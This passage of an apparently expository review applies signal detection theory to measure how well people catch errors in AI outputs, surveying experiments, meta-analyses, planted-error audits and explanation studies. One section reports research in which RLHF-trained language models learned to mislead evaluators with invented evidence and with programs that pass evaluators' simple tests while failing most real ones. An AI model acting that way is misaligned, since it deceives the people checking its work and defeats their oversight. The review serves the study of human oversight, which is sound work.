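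Their d' measures how well people classified the images. It averaged 0.95 without advice, 2.46 on trials with correct advice and 0.28 on trials with incorrect advice. This gap shows that the advice influenced people, but it doesn't measure error detection, since someone who copied all the advice would have an even larger gap. The same estimation method would still work for second-order d'.

### Averaging and unequal curves

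Another way to avoid infinite values is to average people's rates before taking z-scores, as Berger and colleagues did within each dataset. In one of their skin cancer datasets, 20 dermatologists each judged 24 images with an AI that was 83% accurate. Each dermatologist therefore saw only about four errors, which would have made individual d' values nearly meaningless.

Averaging people's hit and false-alarm rates before calculating d' can understate their sensitivity when their thresholds differ. Suppose two reviewers both have a d' of 1, but one has a c of −1.5 and the other a c of +1.5. Their hit rates are 98% and 16%, and their false-alarm rates are 84% and 2%. The averages are 57% and 43%, which give a d' of only 0.34. The d' of 0.43 calculated earlier from Berger and colleagues' pooled rates may therefore understate a typical participant's sensitivity.

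Pooling raw counts across reviewers can instead inflate d'. Suppose one reviewer accepts 90% of outputs at random from an AI that is right 90% of the time, and another accepts 10% at random from an AI that is right half the time. If each sees 100 outputs, their combined counts give an HR of 61%, a FAR of 23% and a d' of about 1, even though neither reviewer can tell right outputs from wrong ones.

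When the two curves have unequal widths, d' changes with the reviewer's threshold, even with unlimited data. In the earlier case, the incorrect-output curve is twice as wide as the correct-output curve, and their averages are one standard deviation of the correct-output curve apart. A strict reviewer who accepts half of the correct outputs will accept 31% of the incorrect ones, for a d' of 0.5. If the same reviewer becomes more lenient and accepts 98% of the correct outputs, they will accept 69% of the incorrect ones, and d' will be 1.5. An experimenter would conclude that sensitivity had tripled when only the threshold had moved. Ratings guard against this mistake because the slope of the ROC, replotted in z-scores, gives the ratio of the two widths.

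### Which cases the disagreements leave out

Cases where the dermatologist and the software disagree are rarely typical of all cases. Suppose 60 of 100 photographs are clear and 40 are blurred. The dermatologist and the software each judge 95% of the clear ones and 60% of the blurred ones correctly, and their errors are independent within each group. They will disagree about roughly 6 clear photographs and 19 blurred ones. Blurred photographs make up 40% of the cases but 77% of the disagreements, so a d' calculated from the disagreements mostly describes how well the dermatologist judges blurred photographs.

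This makes it hard to compare people. A more skilled dermatologist will disagree with the software about different photographs than a less skilled one, so her d' will be measured on different photographs. Replacing the software also changes which photographs they disagree about, even if the dermatologist and the full set of photographs stay the same.

The software makes 19 errors in this example, and the dermatologist independently makes the same mistake in about 6.5 of them. The calculation excludes these cases because the two agree. That is reasonable for studying advice-taking, but it leaves out a third of the errors, including many of the hardest to catch. Anyone testing whether a human check catches errors should therefore also report the share of all errors that reach the final decision.

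### Is a wrong outcome evidence of bad judgement?

The common definition of appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also adopts, counts every accepted error as over-reliance, even when the person reasoned well. If a dermatologist knows that the software is right about 97% of clear photographs and sees no reason for doubt, accepting its label is sensible even if the label turns out to be wrong. Guo and colleagues favour judging decisions by what the person could expect when they made them.

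Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can fault people's decisions in an experiment only if an ideal reasoner with the same information could have worked out the best decision. The reasoner would need to know the options, how the researchers will score them, and enough about how the information relates to the truth.

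In a hypothetical experiment on booking flights, a participant gains 0.5 for booking a punctual flight and loses 1 for booking a delayed one. The participant loses 0.5 for declining a punctual flight and gains 0.8 for declining a delayed one. The participant should therefore decline whenever the chance of delay is above about 36%. Declining a flight with a 40% chance of delay is the correct decision, but most such flights will leave on time, so a researcher who counts only right and wrong predictions would usually record it as a mistake.

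Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Thirty-nine drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those gave participants enough information to find the best decision in at least one condition. In 25 of the 39, the researchers scored decisions by a different rule from the one they used to reward participants. Such experiments can't show that participants reasoned badly, though they can still show that an AI raised accuracy.

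Signal detection theory answers part of this objection by separating sensitivity (d') from the response criterion (c). A researcher can compare a person's c with the best c for their d' and the AI's accuracy to distinguish accepting too many AI outputs from being unable to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

The distinction matters in one of Guo and colleagues' reanalyses, of an experiment on law school admission questions. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this caused little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, which a general warning to trust it less wouldn't fix.

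A low d' doesn't by itself show that people judged badly. If the photograph and the software's label contain only enough evidence for a d' of 0.5, nobody can do better with them. Similarly, a poorly placed criterion doesn't by itself show bad judgment, because the best c depends on the AI's accuracy, which participants may not know.

To find out whether people wasted information, the experimenter needs to estimate how well an ideal reasoner would have done with it. Guo and colleagues' benchmark is meant to provide this estimate, but it is hard to calculate when every case is unique, as with written reviews. Treating the observed answers as certain makes the ideal reasoner look too good. Grouping similar cases avoids this but discards information, which makes the ideal reasoner look too weak. Guo and colleagues used the first method for their main results and report that the second supported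 the same conclusions.

### Testing overseers with planted errors

In daily work, nobody can calculate an overseer's FAR without finding out which outputs were wrong. An organisation can solve this by planting known errors among the real outputs and counting how many the overseer accepts. Estimating a FAR of about 30% to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 80 errors. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, collecting 80 natural errors would take about 8,000 cases, and someone would still have to identify the errors.

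The test must also include outputs that the organisation knows to be correct, because an overseer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. An overseer who catches 70% of planted errors has a d' of 1.8 if they accept 90% of correct outputs, but only 0.3 if they accept 40%.

Planted errors should resemble the AI's real ones. Swapping the labels on some photographs would produce many obvious mistakes, whereas the AI's own mistakes may occur mostly on ambiguous photographs, where people struggle too. Planting errors also makes them more common than in normal work, which can change how readily reviewers accept outputs. If reviewers miss a planted error, the organisation has to remove it before anyone acts on it.

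A test like this could help show compliance with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to test compliance. An auditor could use a checklist covering, for example, whether a stop button exists and whether the overseer has heard about the tendency to overtrust AI. Or researchers could observe overseers at work and measure whether they detect incorrect outputs and override them correctly.

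The checklist requires few resources, but a system can pass it even if its overseer catches no errors. Direct testing provides evidence of effectiveness, but it needs specialist staff, and the results may not apply to a different workplace or an updated system. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

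At that time, standards bodies were still working out how to test for compliance. The obligations for high-risk systems have since been postponed to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

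## How well do people tell correct AI outputs from incorrect ones?

In most experiments where this ability can be calculated, people are only slightly better than chance at telling correct AI outputs from incorrect ones, though in a few they do very well. The ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed cover 41,809 choices by 1,229 people in very different tasks. The last column of the table shows how often a person working alone disagreed with the AI.

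| Task | People | Cases | AI accuracy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, first study | 109 dermatologists | 196 | 80% | 33% |
| Skin lesions, second study | 20 dermatologists | 24 | 83% | 35% |
| Colonoscopy videos | 10 experts | 504 | 79% | 20% |
| Colonoscopy videos | 11 non-experts | 504 | 79% | 25% |
| Beer reviews, positive or negative | 92 online workers | 50 | 84% | 30% |
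| Book reviews, positive or negative | 91 online workers | 50 | 84% | 22% |
| Hotel reviews, genuine or fake | 80 online workers | 319 | 87% | 49% |
| Videos, real or deepfake | 304 online participants | 54 | 78% | 42% |
| Political headlines, true or false | 241 members of the public | 40 | 52% | 48% |
| Rearrest within three years | 271 online workers | 1,983 | 67% | 38% |

The AIs were mostly small, specialised systems, such as image classifiers for skin lesions and a statistical formula for predicting rearrest. The only chatbot was ChatGPT 3.5, which checked the headlines.

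The AI was right 77% of the time, averaged over the datasets. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted 34% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, which gives a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63. As a result, the team was right about 4.5 percentage points more often than the person alone, but 3.5 points less often than the AI alone.

These figures are rough, because they treat averages over very different datasets as if they described one person. We can check them using Berger and colleagues' estimates of people's accuracy with and without advice. Those estimates imply that advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points where it was wrong. With an AI that is right 77% of the time, the net gain is 3 points instead of 4.5. Dividing each change by the largest change possible gives a hit rate of about 20% and a false-alarm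 rate of about 9%, for a d' of about 0.5 and a c of about +1.1. Both methods show low sensitivity, but they give different estimates of how reluctant people were. One likely reason for the difference is that the rearrest data make up 62% of all cases, so they count for more in the second method.

The clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' data were reluctant too. The rates given earlier imply a d' of 0.33 and a c of +1.15 in disagreements for the radiologists who read knee scans, and a d' of 0.85 and a c of +0.65 for the medical professionals who read heart tracings.

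Some of the reluctance in Berger and colleagues' data may come from the scoring. In the deepfake study and one of the skin lesion studies, people moved a slider between two answers, and Berger and colleagues converted its position into a yes or a no. Someone who went from 90% sure that a video was real to 55% after seeing the AI's warning would count as having ignored the advice.

The headlines dataset has a different problem. ChatGPT 3.5 labelled 90% of the false headlines as false, but it labelled 65% of the true ones "unsure" and another 20% false. Berger and colleagues followed the original researchers in counting "unsure" as wrong, so about two-thirds of the AI's errors were "unsure" answers to true headlines. Readers don't need to detect an error to avoid being misled by "unsure", so a d' from this dataset is weak evidence of how well they catch confident mistakes.

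### Why the same d' can be enough on one task and not another

Sensitivity (d') and criterion both varied widely across the ten datasets. On the hotel reviews, the AI was far more accurate than people, yet they had low sensitivity and were reluctant to take its advice. On the book reviews, people were slightly more accurate than the AI, and their criterion was close to neutral.

These differences in accuracy affect how much sensitivity people need. We calculate that a person with a neutral threshold and errors independent of the AI's would need a d' of about 0.4 on the book reviews, and about 2.2 on the hotel reviews, for the team to beat both the person and the AI alone. People judging the book reviews would need a much higher d' to match a procedure in which a second person breaks ties.

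The low d' on hotel reviews isn't surprising, because people who can hardly tell a genuine review from a fake one have little evidence with which to check the AI. But within the same task, Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference in either d' or c between high and low performers. They used the five studies in which the same people worked with and without advice, and split the participants into three groups by their unaided accuracy.

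Part of the explanation may be that skilled and unskilled people disagree with the AI about different cases, which could hide an advantage in sensitivity. But that doesn't explain why the weakest performers, who had the most to gain from the AI, were no more willing than others to accept its advice. Berger and colleagues conclude that people don't adapt their use of advice to their own ability.

### A task on which people did well

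Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (2022), found much better performance. They asked 132 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. Each person worked with one of three image classifiers: one less accurate than people, one about as accurate, and one more accurate. For 192 of the 256 photographs, the screen showed the classifier's output beside the picture, with darker green for categories with higher confidence. Participants chose a category, rated their own confidence, and then learned the right answer.

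People labelled photographs more accurately with a classifier than without one, even when the classifier was less accurate than they were. Their accuracy also came close to the highest accuracy possible with perfect sensitivity, which the researchers calculated by counting a photograph as correct if either the person or the classifier had labelled it correctly.

A team would normally need a very high d' to come close to that ceiling. If the person and the AI are equally accurate, there are two options, and the person has a neutral threshold, the team achieves a fraction 2Φ(d'/2) − 1 of the possible gain, which is the difference between the ceiling and either member's accuracy. A d' of 0.43 gives 17% of that gain, and reaching 80% requires a d' of about 2.6.

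Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest three reasons for the good performance. People are experts at recognising everyday objects and know how good they are at it. Having to rate their confidence made them stop and think. And because they learned the right answer after every photograph, they could work out when to trust the classifier. The experiment doesn't show how much each reason mattered, since all three applied to every participant. Feedback after every case is the hardest of the three to reproduce at work. A dermatologist, for example, may wait days for a biopsy result and never get one for most moles.

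The task was also easier in some ways than accepting or rejecting a single answer. When the classifier's confidence was low, it highlighted several categories, so a person who doubted the darkest one could pick another. That person could be right even when their own unaided answer and the classifier's top category were both wrong, so the ceiling wasn't a strict limit. A suggestion may also have helped people recognize the object, since looking for an oven in a blurred photograph is easier than naming the object unprompted. Because participants saw the classifier's output before answering, we can't count how often they switched to it. The study is good evidence that a team can perform close to the ceiling, but it doesn't provide a d' to compare with Berger and colleagues'.

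### Misleading predictions about patients

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment with the opposite result. Morey, Rayo and Woods asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten patients each and rate from 0 to 10 how concerned they were that the patient would need emergency care. Everyone saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's percentage prediction of an emergency, its annotations of the relevant data, both, or neither. The researchers counted higher concern for emergency patients and lower concern for the others as better performance.

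Accurate AI predictions improved people's performance by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones reduced it by more than 100%. These percentages aren't changes in accuracy, and the university's account leaves out how the researchers calculated them. A fall of more than 100% would make sense if the score was how much more people worried about emergency patients than about the others. People would then have worried more about the patients who were fine.

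The annotations gave little protection against misleading predictions. People's ratings followed the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, even when the annotated data didn't support it. Rayo said the bar overrode everything else.

People who follow both good and bad predictions have a strongly negative c. The participants in Berger and colleagues' datasets mostly erred toward rejecting predictions instead. Study design may account for much of this difference. In six of the ten datasets, people had already given their own answer, which they could then defend, whereas the nurses and students saw the prediction along with the patient's data. Most of that group were students, who may also have had little confidence in their own reading of the data.

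The experiment doesn't give a d', because people never accepted or rejected anything. As in Peters and Scharlau's experiment, the gap between results with good and bad advice measures how much the advice influenced people, not how well they detected errors. The experiment does show that the evidence on the screen wasn't enough to make people override the AI, even when that evidence contradicted its advice.

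### What a hundred experiments on accuracy can show

Vaccaro and colleagues combined results from much more research. From 5,126 papers, they selected 74 that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and described 106 experiments, which yielded 370 comparisons.

Because the experiments used different scores, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each comparison into Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. A positive g means the team did better than whatever it was compared with.

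| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team and human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team and better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Team and better member, when the human is better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Team and better member, when the AI is better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Team and better member, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Team and better member, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

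On average, the experiments showed weak but not strong synergy. Teams usually outperformed both the human alone and the AI alone when the human was the better of the two, but fell short of the AI when the AI was better. In over 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it, which would mean they have a higher d'.

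The same pattern could arise without any difference in sensitivity. Suppose someone adopts 42% of the AI's right answers and 16% of its wrong ones when they disagree, which gives a d' of 0.8 and a c of +0.6. If the person alone is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the team will be right 82% of the time and beat both. If we swap the two accuracies but keep the adoption rates the same, the team will be right 78% of the time, 2 points below the AI. The person judges advice equally well in both cases, but their reluctance to accept it does much more harm when the AI is the stronger member.

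The experiment with hotel reviews and bird photographs described earlier better supports Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation. On the hotel reviews, the team was about as accurate as it would have been if people had adopted the AI's answer at random in 78% of disagreements, so the result is compatible with a d' of zero. On the birds, the team was more accurate than either people or the AI alone. If people kept the answers on which they and the AI agreed, this result requires a d' of at least 1.5 in disagreements under the equal-variance model, however much their errors overlapped. Better judgement of the AI's answers therefore probably contributed to the better result on birds in this experiment.

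The meta-analysis as a whole can't distinguish between the two explanations, because accuracy alone doesn't determine hit and false-alarm rates. The result for creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, is even weaker evidence about sensitivity, since those tasks often have no single correct output to accept or reject.

Results also differ greatly between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation in the comparison with the better of the human or AI alone reflects these differences rather than chance, so the average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular clinic or office. Researchers also chose which experiments to run, and mostly had people choose from a fixed set of options, which may not resemble how people use AI outside the laboratory.

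### Judging a language model by its explanation

A language model can explain its answer in several paragraphs, which gives people more to examine than a label alone. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can tell from these explanations if the answer is right. Participants saw a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

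The researchers compared people's estimates with the model's internal confidence, which participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer. For trivia questions, it was the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true. We calculated the d' values in the table from the AUC, using the equal-variance model.

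| Model and questions | People's AUC | Model's AUC | People's d' | Model's d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The models' internal confidence contained much more information about which answers were right, but the explanations conveyed very little of it.

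In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered each question themselves after seeing the model's answer. They kept its answer 82% of the time. The model was right about 50% of the time overall, but only 39% of the time when participants changed its answer. By our calculation, they kept about 86% of its right answers and 78% of its wrong ones, which gives a d' of about 0.3 and a c of about −0.9. Their choices show about the same sensitivity as their probability estimates. Although the answers they changed were usually wrong, their replacements were right only 33% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by keeping all the model's answers.

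Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that most participants would have no expertise in, and they didn't let those judging trivia answers look anything up. The results therefore show how much people can learn from a model's explanation when they have almost no evidence of their own. An expert, or anyone with a search engine, could do much better. The researchers also picked questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, less often than they would be on easier questions.

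A second experiment varied the length of the explanation and how sure the model sounded. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with only a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, a difference the researchers attributed to chance.

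How sure the model sounded had a strong effect too. The wording in this experiment was unrelated to the model's actual confidence, so Steyvers and colleagues kept only the trials in which the two matched, to simulate a model that sounds unsure when it is unsure. People's AUC was higher in these trials than with the models' ordinary explanations, but their final answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate.

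### When training makes errors harder to catch

How well people detect errors also depends on how developers train the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust a language model to produce outputs people rate highly, usually using a second model that predicts the ratings. If raters can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, this training can reward a model for sounding right.

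In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judge the outputs of two small, now outdated models. They trained LLaMA-2-7B to answer questions about long passages and Deepseek-Coder-7B to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. For the passages, 35 people saw the model's choice between two answers and its argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked, and could run their own tests.

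RLHF barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but people approved more of them. The false-alarm rates in the table come from questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | False-alarm rate | Wrong judgements | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings from the same task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Passages, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
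| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

If the share of correct outputs stayed the same, the other columns show that the higher false-alarm rate reflects poorer discrimination, not just greater leniency. Approving more correct outputs raises the approval rate and lowers the rate of wrong judgements by the same amount, while approving more incorrect outputs raises both equally. For the programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and wrong judgements by 14.4, so practically all the extra approvals went to programs that didn't work. If the hit rate was unchanged, d' fell by about 0.5.

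On the passages, when the model was trained on general chatbot ratings, people also approved about 1 more right answer per 100 outputs. When it was trained on ratings from the same task, they approved more wrong answers and about 5 fewer right ones per 100 outputs. In that case, 58.5% of their judgements were wrong, compared with the 50% expected from flipping a coin.

Errors became harder to see after RLHF, even though people put in no less effort. They used the full three minutes on the passages before and after, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards (558 seconds compared with 540). Before RLHF, the model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, which revealed the error. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and people found its invented evidence more convincing. Its programs also became harder to read, so people relied more on tests, and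 some faulty programs passed every test they wrote.

For the programs, this followed fairly directly from the reward. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. To imitate that checking, they rewarded the model whenever a program passed the two simplest tests available. The model learned to pass the kind of simple tests people used to catch its errors, but it didn't write more programs that worked. In one example, a faulty program written before the training failed the evaluator's first test, though it passed 58% of the full set. A faulty program written after the training passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set.

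What the models were rewarded for matters more here than the use of reinforcement learning. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead of for seeming correct to people, the models improved at the tasks, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The exact rates shouldn't be applied to current models, which are trained differently and are much more capable. The time limits matter too, since three minutes isn't long to check an argument against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

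### Newer language models

Studies of newer models report fewer rates that can be converted to d'. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues described earlier, people who saw answers from GPT-5-mini gained mainly by adopting right answers and little from spotting wrong ones, which fits the older results.

In medicine, the evidence is too uncertain to show whether clinicians benefit from working with a language model. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, describes a 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues in which some results favoured clinicians working with a language model. But the combined estimates were so imprecise that a new study could plausibly find either a benefit or a harm. Factual errors also remained fairly common in several settings, even where the models improved the quality of clinical documentation.

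*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) studied how people evaluate language models' answers and concluded that fluent writing and citations can hide factual mistakes. Fluency and citations lower d' only if they add more to the credibility of wrong answers than to that of right ones, as seems to have happened with the invented evidence in Wen and colleagues' experiment. *Plausibility as Failure* also found that checking the answers was hard work for the evaluators, and suggests that this probably made their judgements less consistent.

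*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) used a design that suits signal detection better. Twenty-four people each judged 15 outputs that GPT-5 wrote in response to questions from a critical thinking test. The outputs were 42 to 150 words long, and each contained step-by-step reasoning and a final yes or no. Eight were correct, and the researchers had planted errors in the other seven. Since they knew which outputs were wrong, they could count both hits and false alarms. But each person saw only seven incorrect outputs, so the design is better for estimating a group's sensitivity than an individual's.

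The researchers planted each error by changing the final conclusion and leaving the reasoning intact. A reader can therefore catch the error without knowing the right answer, by noticing that the conclusion doesn't follow from the reasoning. Wen and colleagues' evaluators easily caught this kind of contradiction. When GPT-5 makes its own mistakes, its reasoning may be consistent with the wrong conclusion, and people would probably find those mistakes much harder to notice.

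## What raises sensitivity, and what only changes how much people accept?

Because people usually tell correct AI outputs from incorrect ones only slightly better than chance, researchers have tried many ways to help them. Researchers can judge each one by its effect on the hit rate (HR) and the false-alarm rate (FAR). If people accept more correct outputs and fewer incorrect ones, their sensitivity has risen. If they accept more of both or fewer of both, only their threshold may have changed.

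Suppose dermatologists at a clinic check diagnoses made by software that is right 80% of the time. The clinic tries two changes. One puts a "clinically validated" seal on every diagnosis, and the other adds a magnified view of the mole's border.

| | HR | FAR | d' | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 | 69% |
| With the seal | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 | 77% |
| With the magnified view | 77% | 23% | 1.5 | 0 | 77% |

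The two changes improve accuracy equally, but the seal increases the number of errors that get through from about 6 to 10 per 100 moles, while the magnified view reduces it to between 4 and 5. A clinic that measured only accuracy would miss this difference. The seal's benefit also depends on the software being good. If the software were right only half the time, dermatologists who saw the seal would be right 67% of the time, less often than without it. Those who saw the magnified view would still be right 77% of the time.

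When the hit rate and false-alarm rate move in the same direction, one has to compare z-scores instead of percentages. If the hit rate rises from 90% to 95% and the false-alarm rate from 50% to 64%, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 31, but d' stays at about 1.3.

Langer and colleagues group the factors that affect error detection into features of the system (such as explanations and screen layout), the task (such as feedback and the order of steps) and the person (such as what overseers know and expect).

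### Explanations

An explanation might highlight the words that most influenced an AI's label, colour the important parts of a photograph, or show similar past cases. Researchers hoped that seeing an AI's reasons would help people notice when they were bad.

Two early experiments tested this on written reviews. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues asked people whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative. Everyone in the AI conditions saw the AI's label and confidence, and some also saw one of four types of explanation. The first highlighted the most influential words for the AI's label, and the second highlighted words for both possible labels. The third showed highlights for the AI's label only when the AI was confident enough, and the fourth worked similarly but used phrases chosen by a human expert.

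Berger and colleagues reanalysed these data and compared each condition with the same benchmark. We calculate from their comparisons that no explanation changed accuracy by more than about 2 percentage points on either kind of review.

Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment on genuine and fake hotel reviews seems to show the opposite. People who saw an explanation or a statement of the AI's accuracy alongside its label did much better than people who saw the label alone. The table gives our calculation from the same set of comparisons.

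| Shown with the label | Gain over the label alone |
|---|---|
| Statement of the AI's accuracy | 13 points |
| Heatmap of influential words | 11 points |
| Example reviews | 8 points |
| Random heatmap | 7 points |

The random heatmap contained no information about whether a label was right, yet it helped almost as much as the examples did. It probably made the AI look more credible, so people accepted its labels more often. Because the AI was far more accurate than people on this task, accepting more of its labels is enough to explain a large gain. Even the 13-point gain from the accuracy statement could come from people switching to the AI's answer at random in an extra 35% of disagreements. The real heatmap did about 4 points better than the random one. It might have helped people somewhat in judging individual labels, but uncertainty in the estimates could also account for the difference.

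Berger and colleagues compared 16 conditions, with 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people, to ordinary AI advice. Fifteen of the conditions came from the two experiments on reviews, and the other came from a study of dermatologists. The researchers found no clear overall pattern in either d' or c.

Only 11 of the conditions, however, gave people both a label and a real explanation. In three of the hotel-review conditions, people saw an explanation but no label, so they had no AI answer to accept or reject. Another condition used the random heatmap, and another gave only the AI's accuracy. The estimates for the hotel reviews are also the least reliable, because few people judged each review. The result is therefore better evidence against a large, general benefit than against any benefit at all.

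The dermatologists received the most elaborate explanations. The software named the features it had detected in a mole, such as those typical of melanoma, and marked where they were. The dermatologists diagnosed the same moles three times, first alone, then with the software's diagnosis, and finally with its explanation as well. They were no more accurate with the explanation than with the diagnosis alone, even though they had already seen each mole twice by then.

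Two other experiments that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed allow a more direct check, because we can use the reported figures to calculate how often people accepted correct and wrong recommendations. In one, people saw either static or interactive explanations. With static explanations, they accepted 85% of the AI's correct recommendations and 87% of its wrong ones. With interactive explanations, they accepted 86% and 92%. Neither kind enabled people to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, and the interactive kind may have made them slightly more willing to accept wrong ones.

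In the other experiment, people without explanations had a d' of about 0.43. When explanations highlighted features relevant to the task, people accepted 66% of the correct recommendations and 55% of the wrong ones, for a d' of about 0.28. They accepted 61% of all recommendations in that condition, compared with 60% without explanations and 56.5% when the explanations highlighted features associated with gender. The content of the explanations therefore changed how often people accepted recommendations, but it didn't help them find the errors, because a recommendation can draw on a gendered feature and still be correct, or draw only on relevant features and be wrong. Accuracy was slightly lower with either kind of explanation than with none.

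### When an explanation exposes an error

An explanation raises sensitivity if it looks worse to the reader when the output is wrong. Suppose software diagnoses 100 moles from photographs and gets 80 right, and a heatmap shows which part of each photograph influenced it most. The heatmap highlights a ruler lying next to the mole in 6 of the 20 wrong diagnoses, but in only 1 of the 80 correct ones. A dermatologist who rejects those 7 diagnoses and accepts the rest will be right about 85 moles.

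If the heatmap instead covers the mole's border every time, it will look sensible whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. It may reassure the dermatologist, but it can't help her find errors. Similarly, the long explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers without helping them judge which were right.

An explanation could help a real dermatologist, even though it adds nothing to the theoretical maximum, because she can't work out the heatmap's contents from the photograph. For it to help, the heatmap has to reflect what actually influenced the software, and she has to know that a ruler is irrelevant to a diagnosis. Someone judging whether a hotel review is fake may not know enough to tell whether a highlighted word, such as "Chicago", is a good reason for the AI's answer.

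Some errors also have plausible reasons behind them. A harmless mole can have the ragged border that is typical of melanoma. If an AI calls it melanoma and points to the border, the explanation is accurate and relevant but still misleading. Explanations should help most with AIs that make errors for obviously bad reasons, and least with AIs whose errors resemble an expert's.

### How the output looks on the screen

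In *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023), researchers in Dresden ran two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted, and analysed the results with signal detection theory. In one, they varied what people learned before they started checking. In the other, they varied the design of the information on the screen during the task. Both changes significantly affected how well people detected errors.

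Design can matter a lot in this kind of task because the evidence needed to check an output often already exists. If software reads an invoice and reports a total of €1,540, anyone can compare that figure with the invoice. Putting the relevant line of the invoice next to the extracted total makes an error easy to see and gives no reason to reject a correct total, so it should raise sensitivity. A green tick beside every total would only encourage people to accept the totals, whether or not they are correct.

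A mole offers no such shortcut, so results from checking extracted information may not carry over to medical diagnosis.

### Feedback after each case

Feedback on whether each answer was right could help people learn how often the AI is right and adjust their threshold. It could also help them learn what the AI's errors look like, which would raise their sensitivity.

Most experiments give people no chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback. Only 10 of the 74 included conditions in which people were told the right answer after each case. They also cite a survey by Lai and colleagues in which only 6 of 124 studies gave such feedback.

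The table compares the human-AI team with the better of its two members. As before, a positive g means the team did better. The brackets give 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Conditions with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

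When people got explanations but no feedback, teams clearly did worse than their better member. When people got both explanations and feedback, teams tended to do better than their better member, though the interval includes zero. The two conditions differed by 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, the analysis found no sign that feedback mattered.

Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations mainly help when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is. For example, a dermatologist who sees heatmaps and later gets biopsy results could discover that the AI is usually wrong when it bases a diagnosis on a ruler in the image. She might miss this pattern if she lacked either the heatmaps, which show when the AI relied on the ruler, or the biopsy results, which show whether the diagnosis was right.

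That account would mean a gain in sensitivity. If feedback only taught people how often the AI is right, it should have helped without explanations too. But the evidence that it didn't help without explanations is weak, and g measures accuracy, so it can't be used to tell whether people's thresholds or their sensitivity changed.

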